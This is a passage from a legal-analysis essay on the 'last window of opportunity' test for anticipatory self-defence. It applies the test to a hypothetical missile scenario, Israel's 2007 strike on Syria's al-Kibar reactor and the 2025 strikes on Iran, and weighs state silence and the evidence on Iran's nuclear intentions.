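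Governments then took up Bethlehem's list. The Obama administration endorsed it in a report on the legal frameworks for American military operations, and tied the new understanding of imminence to the capabilities and techniques of terrorist organisations. In January 2017 Jeremy Wright, the British Attorney General, also endorsed it and referred to whether a state would have another "clear opportunity to act". But he ruled out force against remote threats and threats that have not yet materialised, a more explicit limit than anything in Principle 8. Australia adopted the same reading in 2017. Tsagourias, who supports this reading, names these three governments as its adherents.

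Much of this wording therefore reached government policy through the fight against terrorist groups, and it suits those groups better than it suits states. Deeks points out that many terrorist groups exist only to carry out violent attacks, so there is little question that they will attack once they have the means. The hard part is finding them. A state's weapons program usually stays in one place, and the main doubt is whether the state's leaders would ever use the weapon. Counting the remaining opportunities to act helps a government judge whether it can still reach a target, but not whether the target would attack, so it is less useful against states.

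Tsagourias nonetheless applied both the Chatham House factors and Principle 8 to a state in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). He argued that a state threatened with nuclear attack can defend itself only beforehand, because it may be unable to respond afterwards. Sir Christopher Greenwood, whom Deeks quotes, had similarly reasoned that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional attack would not. These are good reasons to let a state act before the last few hours, but neither writer has shown how to tell whether an attack is coming.

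### An attack due on day 100

An example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose state A learns on day 1 that state B will fire a nuclear missile at it on day 100. B has already built the missile and keeps it in a shed that A's aircraft can destroy. On day 60, B will move it into a deep tunnel. This move is the closing event, because A's bombs cannot reach the tunnel. In a second version, B builds and moves the same missile, but its leaders have not decided to attack anyone.

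| Reading | B has decided to attack on day 100 | B has not decided to attack |
|---|---|---|
| An armed attack must occur | From day 100 | No strike |
| Temporal imminence | In the last days before day 100 | No strike |
| Schmitt's three conditions | Just before day 60 | No strike |
| Contextual imminence | Before day 60, with no fixed date | Unclear |
| 2002 US strategy | Possibly from day 1 | Possibly from day 1 |

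Temporal imminence gives A the right to strike only when it is too late to use it. If an attack counts as imminent two days ahead, A may strike on day 98, but by then the missile has been in the tunnel for 38 days. This is the best argument for the last-window test. A knows that the attack is coming, and making it wait until day 98 would protect only the attacker.

Schmitt's test moves the date forward to the eve of the closing event. B has the missile and has committed itself from the start, so only the last-chance condition changes with time. A may not lawfully strike on day 10, because it can still strike on day 50 and should use the interval to try diplomacy and the Security Council. By day 59 it has to act or lose its chance. If A has few aircraft and needs five nights of bombing to be sure of success, its last chance comes around day 55, so a weak state may lawfully act sooner than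 a strong one.

Contextual imminence gives a similar answer but a less exact date. Suppose the missile stands in a desert until day 45, when B will move it to a shed in the middle of a city. A could still destroy it there until day 60, but only by killing many civilians, so under Principle 8 A can argue that it should strike before day 45.

In the second version of the story, A's air force faces the same deadline, since the missile will be out of reach on day 60 whatever B's leaders intend. But Schmitt's test no longer permits a strike, because B has not committed itself to an attack, and the deadline is not evidence that B will ever fire the missile.

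The two cases also differ in what A stands to lose on day 60. A loses its last chance to stop an attack if B has decided on one, but otherwise it loses its last chance to stop B from acquiring a missile that A cannot destroy. The second loss is still serious, because B could threaten A from then on and A would have to rely on deterrence. But the attack may never come. Several states have built nuclear arsenals since the United States bombed Nagasaki in 1945, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. Every successful weapons program passes a point after which rivals can no longer stop it. If passing that point made an attack imminent, a state could lawfully bomb any hostile program that was about to succeed.

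The contextual reading gives a less clear answer in the second version. The missile exists and could do catastrophic damage, but the probability of an attack is low. Tsagourias concedes in his Lieber Institute article that nobody has settled how the factors relate. A could therefore argue that the gravity of the threat and the approaching deadline outweigh the low probability, while B could cite Wright's exclusion of threats that have not yet materialised.

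Real programs raise a further problem, because the closing event may come before the weapon exists. Suppose B has resolved to attack as soon as it can, but will not finish the missile until day 80, in a workshop that moves underground on day 60. Taken literally, Schmitt's capability condition forbids A to strike while a strike would still work. In his Articles of War article, he suggested that a state could reasonably count the likely near-term acquisition of a nuclear weapon as capability, especially if the adversary could easily put the weapon beyond reach. (He thought the legality of Israel's 2025 strikes arguable either way.)

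That suggestion makes sense if B's resolve is certain. If A has only inferred it, A could prove only the deadline, and would be bombing a weapon that does not exist to stop an attack nobody has ordered.

### Objections and replies

Many governments have never accepted this reading. In 2017, Charles Dunlap, a retired American military lawyer, defended Israel's air strikes on Hezbollah arms shipments in Syria. He argued that the strikes may have been Israel's last clear opportunity to destroy the weapons before Hezbollah hid them among civilians, and that the muted international response might show acceptance of this reasoning. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replied in *Charlie Dunlap's Defence of Israel's Attacks on Hezbollah in Syria*, published on Opinio Juris, that Dunlap had cited only the United States and Britain. The Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly denounced anticipatory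 self-defence. Israel had not claimed anticipatory self-defence, so other governments had no legal argument to answer.

In his Articles of War article on Iran, Tsagourias argues that the American, British and Australian positions deserve weight even if other states have not published their own interpretations of imminence. They do deserve some weight, but the Non-Aligned Movement has made its view known. Its statements would rule out both the last-window test and the Caroline test, although individual members have sometimes argued differently. Niger, a member, condemned the Osirak raid in 1981 because nobody had proved that an attack was imminent. The Movement's statements may therefore overstate how far its members reject all anticipatory self-defence, but they make it hard to argue that states generally accept the widest version of it.

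Even the governments that favour the wider reading have left much of it vague. *Multilateral consensus needed urgently* (Crisis Response Journal, 2022) reports a study by Chris O'Meara of the University of Exeter, who thought Britain and its allies urgently needed to explain how they would respond to "imminent" attacks.

Another objection is that the state that wants to strike also judges the evidence. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, explained why the United States did not rely on Article 51 when it blockaded Cuba. He thought that if self-defence covered threatening deployments even when no attack was imminent, force would become a matter for "unilateral national decision" that nobody could review or even criticise intelligently. Schmitt, who quotes him, admits that the means of checking such claims are weak. The International Court,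 for example, can hear a case only if both states consent.

Schmitt would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the state itself decides whether it has met that standard before it strikes. Tsagourias replies that governments often cannot publish intelligence, so lawyers should not dismiss a claim just because the evidence is secret. That is fair, though published intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 the CIA publicly reported that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

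The difficulty is worst for the commitment condition. Satellite photographs can show that a rival is digging a tunnel, but not what its leaders have decided to do with the weapon inside. A government will therefore tend to have much better evidence that its window is closing than that an attack is coming, and may let the strong evidence of a closing window make up for the weak evidence of an attack.

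Critics also fear that the test will end up allowing preventive self-defence. Magi keeps to temporal imminence because she thinks supporters of preventive self-defence have broadened the concept of imminence to blur the line between the two. Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned in 2002 that other countries would claim the same right, and asked what Americans would say if China used it against Taiwan. Schmitt repeated the warning and accepted that each first strike adds to the practice that a malevolent state could later rely on.

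Defenders of the test answer that it does draw a line. Deeks gives the example of a state planning to attack a foreign store of nuclear weapons. On the last-window view, the state may attack if it has concrete intelligence that the weapons are about to go to a terrorist group, but not if it has only a general worry that they might someday. She admits that it is hard to say what intelligence should be enough and how confident the state must be in it.

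Heller criticises Dunlap but partly defends the test of a last clear opportunity. He points out that a weapon does not become an attack just because it has become hard to hit, and that Hezbollah has not attacked Israel whenever it had the means. But if an attack would become imminent, in the traditional sense, only when the victim could no longer respond without breaking the laws of war, he would let the victim act earlier. In a reply to a reader, he added that this presumes "concrete evidence of a planned attack".

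Heller's phrase is easier to apply than Schmitt's "irrevocably committed". Leaders can usually cancel an attack until the last hour, so on a strict reading Schmitt's condition would hardly ever be met 40 days ahead, and the test would permit little more than the Caroline formula does. On a loose reading it would mean "very hostile and likely to attack", which is how governments see most of their enemies. Concrete evidence of a plan, such as an order, a target list or a date, can exist weeks before an attack, and a government that has it can show it to others.

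## Israel's unexplained 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor

Israel has never given a legal justification for destroying a Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007. It could have repeated much of the last-window argument that the Security Council had rejected after the Osirak raid, with better evidence about what the reactor was for. Almost no government protested, and lawyers disagree about whether the lack of protest made such strikes more acceptable in law.

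### From the raid to the acknowledgement

At dawn, seven Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. The CIA later identified it as a nearly finished reactor that Syria had been building in secret since 2001 with North Korean help. The reactor was modeled on the one North Korea used to make plutonium for weapons.

Leonard Spector and Avner Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* (2008), traced how governments responded to the strike. Syria at first complained only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped explosives on a remote area. Within weeks President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unfinished military building, and Syrian officials later denied that it was nuclear. Syria meanwhile demolished the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Israel imposed a news blackout, and the Bush administration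 ordered its officials not to discuss the strike.

The CIA ended the blackout on 24 April 2008 with a 12-minute video and a briefing. Its officials said the reactor was unsuited to producing electricity or to research, so its obvious purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. But they had only "low confidence" that Syria was pursuing a weapons program, because they had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for extracting plutonium from it. In June Syria agreed to admit IAEA inspectors. The agency later concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

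Israel admitted the strike in March 2018, when its military censor allowed Israeli journalists to describe it without citing foreign sources. Elena Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, looked for a legal argument in the interviews that followed, including those with Ehud Olmert, the prime minister in 2007. She found none, and the only sign that a lawyer was involved was a brief mention that Meni Mazuz, then attorney general, had helped draft the government's decision to attack.

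### The case Israel could have made

Olmert's government could have argued, as Begin's had, that the chance to strike would end once the reactor started. According to Spector and Cohen, Israel might also have lost its chance by taking its suspicions to the IAEA. Syria would then have learned that Israel knew about the site, and could have put heavy defences around it, stalled the inspectors and removed the evidence.

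That would have helped Israel show necessity. Peaceful means are a poor alternative to force if trying them makes force impossible later. Blum could not make this argument about Osirak, since Iraq had declared the reactor and inspectors already visited it. But the argument is too broad if it excuses a government from ever going to the IAEA. Spector and Cohen note that Israel apparently made no diplomatic attempt at all.

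The claim would have been much weaker in showing that an attack was coming. With no known fuel or plutonium plant, Syria was some way from having material for a bomb and further from having the bomb itself. Schmitt's test would also have required proof that Syria's leaders had committed themselves to an attack, which a half-secret construction site could not provide. Spector and Cohen thought few people could argue that Israel had met the traditional standard, and saw the raid as an application of the 2002 American strategy. If Israel had claimed self-defence, it would again have been asking governments to accept preventive self-defence because a deadline was near.

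### Who protested

North Korea strongly condemned the raid, and Spector and Cohen found no other state that did so at the time. Because the public knew almost nothing about the site, some Western journalists took the protest as a sign that North Koreans had been working there. No Arab government commented on the raid, and Iran, Syria's closest ally, was largely silent. The UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament met from 8 October to 2 November without addressing the raid.

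Governments had several opportunities to object to the raid after the CIA briefing. The next day, 25 April 2008, the Security Council debated its work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to the official summary, nobody mentioned the raid or the reactor. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty then met in Geneva until 9 May, where the United States and Canada criticised Syria and North Korea without mentioning that Israel had bombed the site. Syria's delegate did not complain about the raid either, and reaffirmed his country's commitment to the treaty.

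Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, was more critical. He said on 25 April that Israel's unilateral use of force had undermined "the due process of verification", and he deplored that Israel and the United States had not given his agency their information in time. But he did not directly dispute that Israel had a right of self-defence, and in June he added that Syria had been obliged to report any nuclear facility it planned. A few members of the US Congress introduced a resolution supporting Israel's right of self-defence, but the House of Representatives never voted on it.

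The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states, condemned the raid nearly five years later. Its *Final Document* (2012), adopted by heads of state and government at a summit in Tehran that August, called the attack a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter". Accounts of the international silence over the raid often omit this. Neither Chachko's article nor Heller's reply to her mentions it, although a reader pointed it out in the comments.

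### Why governments kept quiet

Lack of information explains governments' silence in the first few months. Green's *An unusual silence* (2007), an article for British lawyers published that October, could draw only on rumours. Early reports had suggested that Syrian defences had chased the aircraft off, later ones that Israel had hit an arms shipment, and the latest that the target was nuclear. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, said in June 2008 that governments in the region had held back because they had been told so little officially, and that they would be more likely to speak after the IAEA's first investigation. The condemnation of 2012 partly supports his explanation. But lack of information cannot explain why governments stayed quiet after the CIA's briefing, or why there were no new protests after Israel's admission in 2018.

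Syria's denial probably mattered more. If Syria had complained to the Security Council, as Iraq did in 1981, other governments would have asked what Israel had hit, and an honest answer would have revealed a reactor that Syria was required to declare. Other states had little reason to protest more strongly than Syria did.

Many governments also disliked the program. Syria, unlike Iraq in 1981, had hidden its reactor, which was designed to make plutonium. Syria was isolated even among Arab governments, some of which may have been pleased by its setback. Spector and Cohen report that Israel had apparently shared its evidence with several important states beforehand. By 2018, Assad had spent years at war with his own people, and the Islamic State had for a time controlled the area around the reactor. As Chachko observes, few governments then wanted to insist on his sovereign rights.

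The best explanation for Israel's own silence is that it feared escalation. Israeli leaders interviewed in 2018 said they had wanted a small, unacknowledged raid so that Assad could deny having a nuclear program and would not have to retaliate. Other governments may have kept quiet for the same reason, but there is less evidence for that.

Spector and Cohen suspected that the silence also reflected a broader change, with states losing confidence in the treaty's enforcement and becoming "cautiously more tolerant" of preventive force. They warned against treating the silence as an endorsement. By September 2007 Iran had defied two Security Council resolutions demanding that it stop enriching uranium. Spector and Cohen may well be right about the mood in 2008, but a government can be glad that a strike happened and still think it illegal.

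### Whether silence counts as acceptance

Dan Joyner, an American international lawyer, went furthest towards treating the silence as consent. In a 2013 post on the blog Arms Control Law, *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense*, he wrote that few states can strike a foreign weapons program, just as few can launch satellites. A handful of cases could therefore create a customary rule if the acting states claimed a legal right and the rest acquiesced. He noted that states had condemned the 1981 Osirak strike, but thought their reaction to al-Kibar probably did amount to acquiescence. He concluded that a right to such strikes was "likely emerging" but not yet law, though he admitted that this was an impression, not a systematic study. His argument requires the acting state to express a belief that it is acting lawfully, and Israel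 expressed none in 2007.

Chachko was more careful, and thought it unwise to conclude that states had accepted a right to strike first. But she suggested that the last-opportunity argument was more plausible for a hidden military reactor in a hostile neighbouring country than it had been for Osirak. She also suggested that the muted response to the strike might mean some states would entertain the argument in such extreme circumstances.

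Heller disagreed the next day in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence*, on Opinio Juris. He argued that a strike without a legal justification cannot help to change the law, because the International Court refused in the Nicaragua case to attribute to states legal views they had not advanced. He also argued, as he had about Israel's strikes on Hezbollah, that states need not answer an attacker who has made no legal claim. Silence counts, he wrote, only when the circumstances call for a reaction. He thought the Non-Aligned Movement had kept quiet because Israel had claimed nothing, which made the Movement's silence "legally costless".

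Under conclusion 10(3) of the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, completed in 2018, a failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence of opinio juris if states "were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction". The Commission explained that a state is in a position to react only if it knows of the practice and has had enough time and ability to respond. Only a few governments could meet that condition before April 2008. Afterwards most governments knew enough to object, and by March 2018 Israel had acknowledged the strike.

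It is harder to say whether the circumstances called for a reaction. Chachko replied to Heller that a strike can call for one even if the attacker offers no legal argument. Hers is the better reading of the International Law Commission's text, which gives the example of a practice that affects the silent state's interests or rights, usually unfavourably, and nowhere requires a legal claim. But it is not obvious that the raid directly harmed the interests of most states, and Syria, which it harmed most, was pretending that little had happened.

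Heller's explanation for the Non-Aligned Movement's silence also fits the evidence poorly, since the Movement condemned the 2007 raid in 2012, when Israel had still neither admitted nor defended it. In May 2013 Israeli aircraft bombed military sites around Damascus. Syria condemned those strikes, and the Movement's coordinating bureau denounced them two days later. The Movement seems to have responded more to a complaint from the victim than to a legal claim from the attacker. Joyner dismissed such statements as judgments of Israel in general, which may be true of some members. But his theory depends on other states acquiescing, and the Movement's members had said in writing that they did not.

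Heller's other argument would be enough even if the Movement had stayed silent. The International Law Commission requires acceptance as law both from the states that carry out a practice and from those able to react to it, and Israel's acceptance was missing. The Commission also excludes conduct that states adopt solely out of political expediency, and it allows a silent state to explain its inaction on grounds other than acceptance, as Fahmy did for the governments of his region. Under these rules, the silence over al-Kibar is poor evidence for a right to bomb reactors.

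In *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Marty Lederman asked in 2012 whether covert action could shape customary international law, especially if leaks led to a generally accepted account of the facts. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, answered that custom forms through public legal claims and reactions to them, so a practice that no state publicly justifies has no legal effect "even if everybody knows it takes place". He thought the raid had no effect for the time being, but that later events might change how lawyers interpret it. That could still happen if Israel published a legal position, because governments that ignored it would then be silent about an actual claim.

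Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) argue in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect by itself, and that lawyers should not lightly presume that a particular silence has one. They found that scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support wider rights to use force. They also catalogued more than 400 self-defence reports that states had sent to the Security Council by the end of 2018, and noted that the UN does not routinely tell its other members about them.

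### Whether Israel doubted its own case

Christine Gray, a leading scholar of the law on force, thought Israel's silence might show that it did not consider pre-emption a plausible legal justification. Green had reached much the same view within weeks of the raid. He argued that Israel was trying to hide from international law rather than dismissing it, because it had learned in 1981 how a weak legal case could hurt it. This inference has some support from the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court said that a state's failure to report to the Security Council may suggest it was not convinced that it was acting in self-defence. Heller's observation that Israel does not usually hesitate to defend unpopular legal positions also lends it some support.

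But a report to the Council would have made the bombing public, and Israel was trying to spare Assad that publicity. Its silence in 2007 is therefore very weak evidence of what its lawyers believed. Its silence in 2018 is better evidence for Gray, since by then the risk of war over the raid had largely passed and Israel was openly proud of it. Even so, hardly anyone was demanding a legal defence after more than ten years, and a government may prefer not to reopen the argument unprompted. Gray could be right, but the interviews better support the explanation that Israel wanted to avoid escalation. Israel may also have had both motives.

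In the discussion of Lederman's question, Craig Martin suggested that states often act covertly because they know they are breaking the law. If so, a series of secret strikes would be evidence against a right to carry them out. Heller mentioned the same possibility for al-Kibar but declined to conclude that the raid had strengthened the prohibition. His caution seems fair, because that conclusion would attribute to Israel a legal view it had never expressed, which is the mistake he had criticised on the other side.

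By not publicly justifying the strike, Israel avoided a Security Council debate and gave other states no argument to reject or copy, but it also lost the chance to cite the raid as a lawful precedent. Silence suited a strike on a single building above ground, and it needed the help of Syria, which said the building was empty. Spector and Cohen noted in 2008 that Iran had about a dozen major nuclear sites, including a heavily shielded underground plant at Natanz, as well as missiles that could reach Israel and allies close to Israel's borders. Israel could not have bombed a program of that size and expected Iran to play down the attack as Syria had.

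## The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began an air war against Iran, striking nuclear plants, missile sites and senior officers. It announced the attack within hours. Israel had been able to keep quiet about its raid on one building in Syria, but it could not hide strikes across a large country that was certain to fire back. Four days later it told the Security Council in writing that this had been its "last window of opportunity". Blum had argued much the same about Osirak without using the phrase. Israel's lawyers soon made the last-window argument secondary. Their main defence was that Israel and Iran had already been at war for years, so Israel needed no new right to strike first.

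### Twelve days of war

Iran, like Iraq in 1981, was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2015 it also agreed with six powers to limit uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran abandoned its commitments in stages. Galbraith (2025) recounts in *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* that Trump, after returning to office, offered Iran talks in March 2025 and threatened force if they failed. Negotiators first met on 12 April, with Oman as go-between, but several rounds produced no agreement. Israel had apparently prepared its attack long before June and delayed it during the talks, partly in the hope of American support.

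On 12 June the board of the IAEA found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked early the next morning. By the end of the war it claimed to have killed about 30 commanders and 11 nuclear scientists, and to have hit eight nuclear-related sites and more than 720 military ones. Israel also bombed a prison that held political prisoners. Iran fired missiles at Israel, and some of them struck homes and a hospital. On 22 June American bombers and submarines attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In response, Iran fired a salvo at an American base in Qatar, after warning Qatar of the attack. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Galbraith cites an estimate that over 1,000 people were killed in Iran, including more than 400 civilians.

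### How Israel's argument changed

On the first day, Israeli officials talked about survival and said little about law. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in a broadcast, reproduced in PBS's *Strike on Iran*, that the operation would "roll back the Iranian threat to Israel's very survival". According to Ynet's *Inside Israel's strike*, the army claimed that Iranian scientists had been secretly working on the parts of a bomb and had sped up in recent months. Defence Minister Israel Katz called the attack "preemptive" and gave a different reason for its timing, saying that Iran was "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear sites (quoted by Schmitt in Articles of War).

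Israel gave the Council its formal account in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). It cited an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs, and the prospect of more attacks by Iran and the armed groups it supports. Sa'ar, the foreign minister, wrote that a "critical development" in the secret weapons program had prompted the operation, but did not say what it was. He added that Iran planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years and had already fired hundreds at Israel in 2024. He did not mention Article 51 or self-defence, and wrote only that Israel would take "all necessary measures" in accordance with international law. He used the phrase "ongoing armed conflict" once, in a passage about Israel's care in choosing its targets.

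Sa'ar also weakened his case by describing the window as the last chance "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons", whereas Schmitt's test concerns the last chance to stop an attack. Read literally, the letter described the kind of strike that the Council had condemned in 1981.

In August the foreign ministry published a long legal paper, which first argued that Iran had started an armed conflict with Israel years earlier, so Israel did not have to meet the rules on resorting to force again in June 2025. As an alternative, it argued that if those rules did apply, Israel had met them by acting against an imminent attack. The ministry denied that the operation was preventive self-defence or a response only to Iran's approaching acquisition of a weapon. It wrote that Iran's government had declared its aim of destroying Israel and had repeatedly acted on it, and that Israel had acted to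 stop that government from taking the last steps to obtaining and deploying a bomb. Sa'ar had mentioned only obtaining a bomb, not deploying it. Gilad Noam, a deputy attorney general, also told the Council that a war already existed and that Israel had acted in its last window to stop Iran, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Unlike Sa'ar, the ministry also explained why the window was closing. It claimed that Iran was advancing all the components of a weapon at once and had scattered the work among military bases, underground sites and built-up areas. Once the parts were ready, it said, Iran could assemble them quickly, and Israel might not notice in time or know where to strike. Blum could name a month in which the Osirak reactor would start, but the event that would close the window in Iran had no date, and outsiders might learn of it only afterwards.

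A government that has to guess when its chance to act will end has some reason to act early. But the ministry's account also makes the last-window claim almost impossible to check, because the claim fits the evidence whether or not there is any visible sign that the chance is ending. The case for self-defence then depends entirely on the evidence that Iran meant to attack, that it was close to being able to, and that only force would stop it.

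### Whether Iran had decided to attack

Israel had stronger evidence of Iran's hostility in 2025 than Blum had of Iraq's in 1981. In May 2025 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, called Israel a cancerous tumour that "must be eradicated and it will be". In February an Iranian general had threatened that a third missile attack would wipe Israel out "at the right time". Iran had already launched two, in April and October 2024, and it armed groups in Lebanon, Gaza and Yemen that had been firing at Israel since October 2023. Sa'ar told the Council that Iran had a strategic plan to eliminate Israel, with concrete steps to carry it out.

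None of this shows a decision to use a nuclear weapon, and the best public evidence suggested that Iran had not made one. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, reported that American agencies still judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not authorised the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iranian officials were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, which probably strengthened those who wanted them. If Iran had not decided to build a bomb, it could not have irrevocably decided to use one. Israel said its intelligence came from recent months, so it may have been newer than Gabbard's, but Israel published nothing that showed such a decision.

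In Articles of War, Schmitt gave three reasons for finding the condition met anyway. If a country's leaders repeatedly call for another's destruction and seem to be acquiring the means, the threatened state may reasonably believe them. If it is unclear whether they mean it, they should bear the risk of being misunderstood. And a state deserves more leeway when a mistake could destroy it. The second reason is fair to the Iranian leaders, who chose their own words, but a rule about who should bear the risk of a mistake does not make an Iranian attack any more likely. Much of that risk also fell on Iranian civilians, who had threatened nobody. The third reason concerns how grave an attack would be, so it would apply equally to any hostile country that might one day have a bomb.

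The threats were also less specific than they sound. Schmitt quotes a contrary view that such rhetoric is mainly for domestic audiences. Tsagourias answers in his own Articles of War article that officials' public statements have legal consequences, as recent indictments of Israeli officials had shown, and that is a good reason to take Khamenei's words seriously. But in his most quoted statement, Khamenei predicted Israel's end without promising to bring it about with a particular weapon, and in May the army commander threatened a "decisive strike" only if Israel made "another mistake".

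Israel's ambassador to the UN made a second claim, that there were signs Iran was planning a new attack on several fronts in the near future. If Israel had proved this, it would have had a much stronger case, one of ordinary anticipatory self-defence that did not need the last-window argument. It offered the public no proof, and a planned missile attack would explain strikes on launchers and commanders much better than strikes on enrichment plants.

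### How close Iran was to a bomb

Israel's firmest evidence concerned Iran's uranium. In its September report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 32.3 kilograms more than four weeks earlier. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but reaching that level from 60 per cent takes little further enrichment. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the stock could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. No other state without nuclear weapons had produced such material, and Iran had no convincing civilian use for so much of it.

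A bomb also needs a device to set the uranium off and some means of delivery. According to American intelligence that Galbraith cites, Iran could have made its uranium usable in a weapon within days, but needed at least a year to fit it into a missile warhead. According to the same reports, Iranian scientists were exploring a cruder weapon that would be quicker to build but would not work well on a ballistic missile. In April 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had the material for a few warheads but not a weapon, and that it would take "a matter of months, not years". Netanyahu gave a similar estimate on the day of the attack, saying that Iran might need a year or only a few months. None of these estimates puts an Iranian bomb a few days or weeks away, and none concerns when Iran would attack.

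The IAEA board's finding of 12 June added less to Israel's case than its timing suggested. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board listed Iran's years of failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. It concluded that inspectors could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. But the hidden program it described had ended in the early 2000s. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the underlying report gave clear evidence that Iran had broken its inspection agreement but no evidence of a current illicit program.

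Schmitt went too far when he wrote that Iran's conduct could only be explained as building a weapon. Inspectors' inability to account for old material was good reason for alarm, but it did not show that Iran was building a bomb. Israel's foreign ministry reasonably answered that inspectors track nuclear material and would not necessarily see work on detonators. It alleged that Iran had been working on uranium metal, devices that start the chain reaction, and explosive systems to compress the core. In support, it cited earlier statements by Israeli officials, which do not help an outside reader judge the allegation.

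Schmitt's capability condition fails if applied literally, because nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. On his looser version, which counts a weapon that the adversary could soon acquire and then hide, capability is the best supported of his three conditions. Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, growing by more than a kilogram a day, was a real and unusual danger and showed what Iran would be able to do.

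### Whether 13 June was the last chance

To meet the last condition, Israel had to show that a strike would soon stop being effective and that nothing short of a strike would be enough.

Much of Iran's program was beyond the reach of Israel's own air force long before June 2025, so if that is what closes the window, it had largely closed already. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, which lies deep underground, and at Natanz, where part of the plant is also buried. Israel had no bombs that could reach the deepest halls, which is why it urged the United States to join the war. The United States did not use its largest bombs at Isfahan, reportedly because that site was too deep even for them. Israel could still hope that killing the people who knew how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon, and destroying their workshops, would stop Iran from building one.

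Katz had another window in mind when he called Iran exposed. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese group Iran had counted on to retaliate. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, wrote in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, published by Just Security, that this had created an operational opportunity that would last until Iran repaired its systems. The foreign ministry also cited Iran's rebuilding as a reason to act quickly.

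Strictly speaking, Iran's air defences are relevant to the last-window test, because a state loses its ability to defend itself when its aircraft can no longer get through, whether a mountain or a missile battery stops them. But repairing air defences is not evidence of a coming Iranian attack, since any country would do it. If a temporary advantage were enough to justify a strike, a state with a strong air force could create its own last window by destroying an enemy's radar. The last-window condition can therefore only limit the timing of a strike once the defender has proved that an attack is coming.

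Peaceful means had not obviously run out either. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June for a sixth round of talks. Shortly before the attack, Trump had said he did not want Israel to go in because it "would blow" the negotiations. The IAEA governors supported the talks in their resolution of 12 June and left for a later meeting the question of when to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom also had until October to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted.

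Israel replied that none of this would have worked. Its ambassador in Washington said on 13 June that the Iranians had no intention of giving up their program. The outlook for the talks was poor, and Trump's 60-day deadline had expired the day before the attack. Trump seemed afterwards to think that Iran had wasted its chances. Iran had responded to the board by immediately announcing that it would open another enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). It also told the IAEA that it would install faster centrifuges at Fordow.

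According to the IAEA, however, Iran wrote on 12 June that the new plant would be at Isfahan and that the agency could examine the design there. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but the war prevented the visit. Israel had also bombed the Osirak reactor shortly before a postponed inspection. One visit would not have settled what Iran intended. But Israel's own estimates allowed for a few months, and it is hard to see why Israel could not wait two days for the talks or a few weeks to see what the board's finding achieved.

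Schmitt suggests one reason is that Iran's guard was probably lower during the talks. He also raises the possibility that the date set for talks in Oman was a joint American and Israeli deception. If so, the talks offered no real alternative to force, but the states claiming self-defence had themselves removed that alternative and could hardly cite its absence to show that force was necessary.

Some critics added that the attack could not destroy the program and might push Iran towards a bomb. Cohen and Shany replied in Just Security that a state's right to defend itself does not depend on its chances of success, since otherwise Poland would have had no right to resist Germany in 1939. But Poland was already under attack. A state that strikes first because force will soon stop working is assuming that force would work now, so its chances of success are part of its case.

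The results were mixed by that measure. Early American assessments put the delay at months, and Israel's foreign ministry claimed only that the threat had been neutralised for the time being. The IAEA had inspected Fordow on 10 June and part of Natanz on 11 June. It withdrew its inspectors when the bombing made their work unsafe, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. A year later, as The Korea Times (2026) reported, the agency still could not return to the bombed sites, and Iran had not told it what had become of the enriched uranium. Israel could not have known all of this on 13 June, and lawyers should judge it on what it knew then. But Israel had given the danger of a program scattered out of sight as its reason for acting, and the outside world knew less about the uranium after the war than before it.

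### The American strikes of 22 June

Dorothy Shea, the US chargé d'affaires at the UN, reported the US strikes in the US Mission's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). Unlike Sa'ar, she invoked Article 51 by name, and she claimed collective self-defence in support of Israel. She also wrote that the strikes had advanced vital American interests, an awkward addition given the Congo judgment's passage on security interests.

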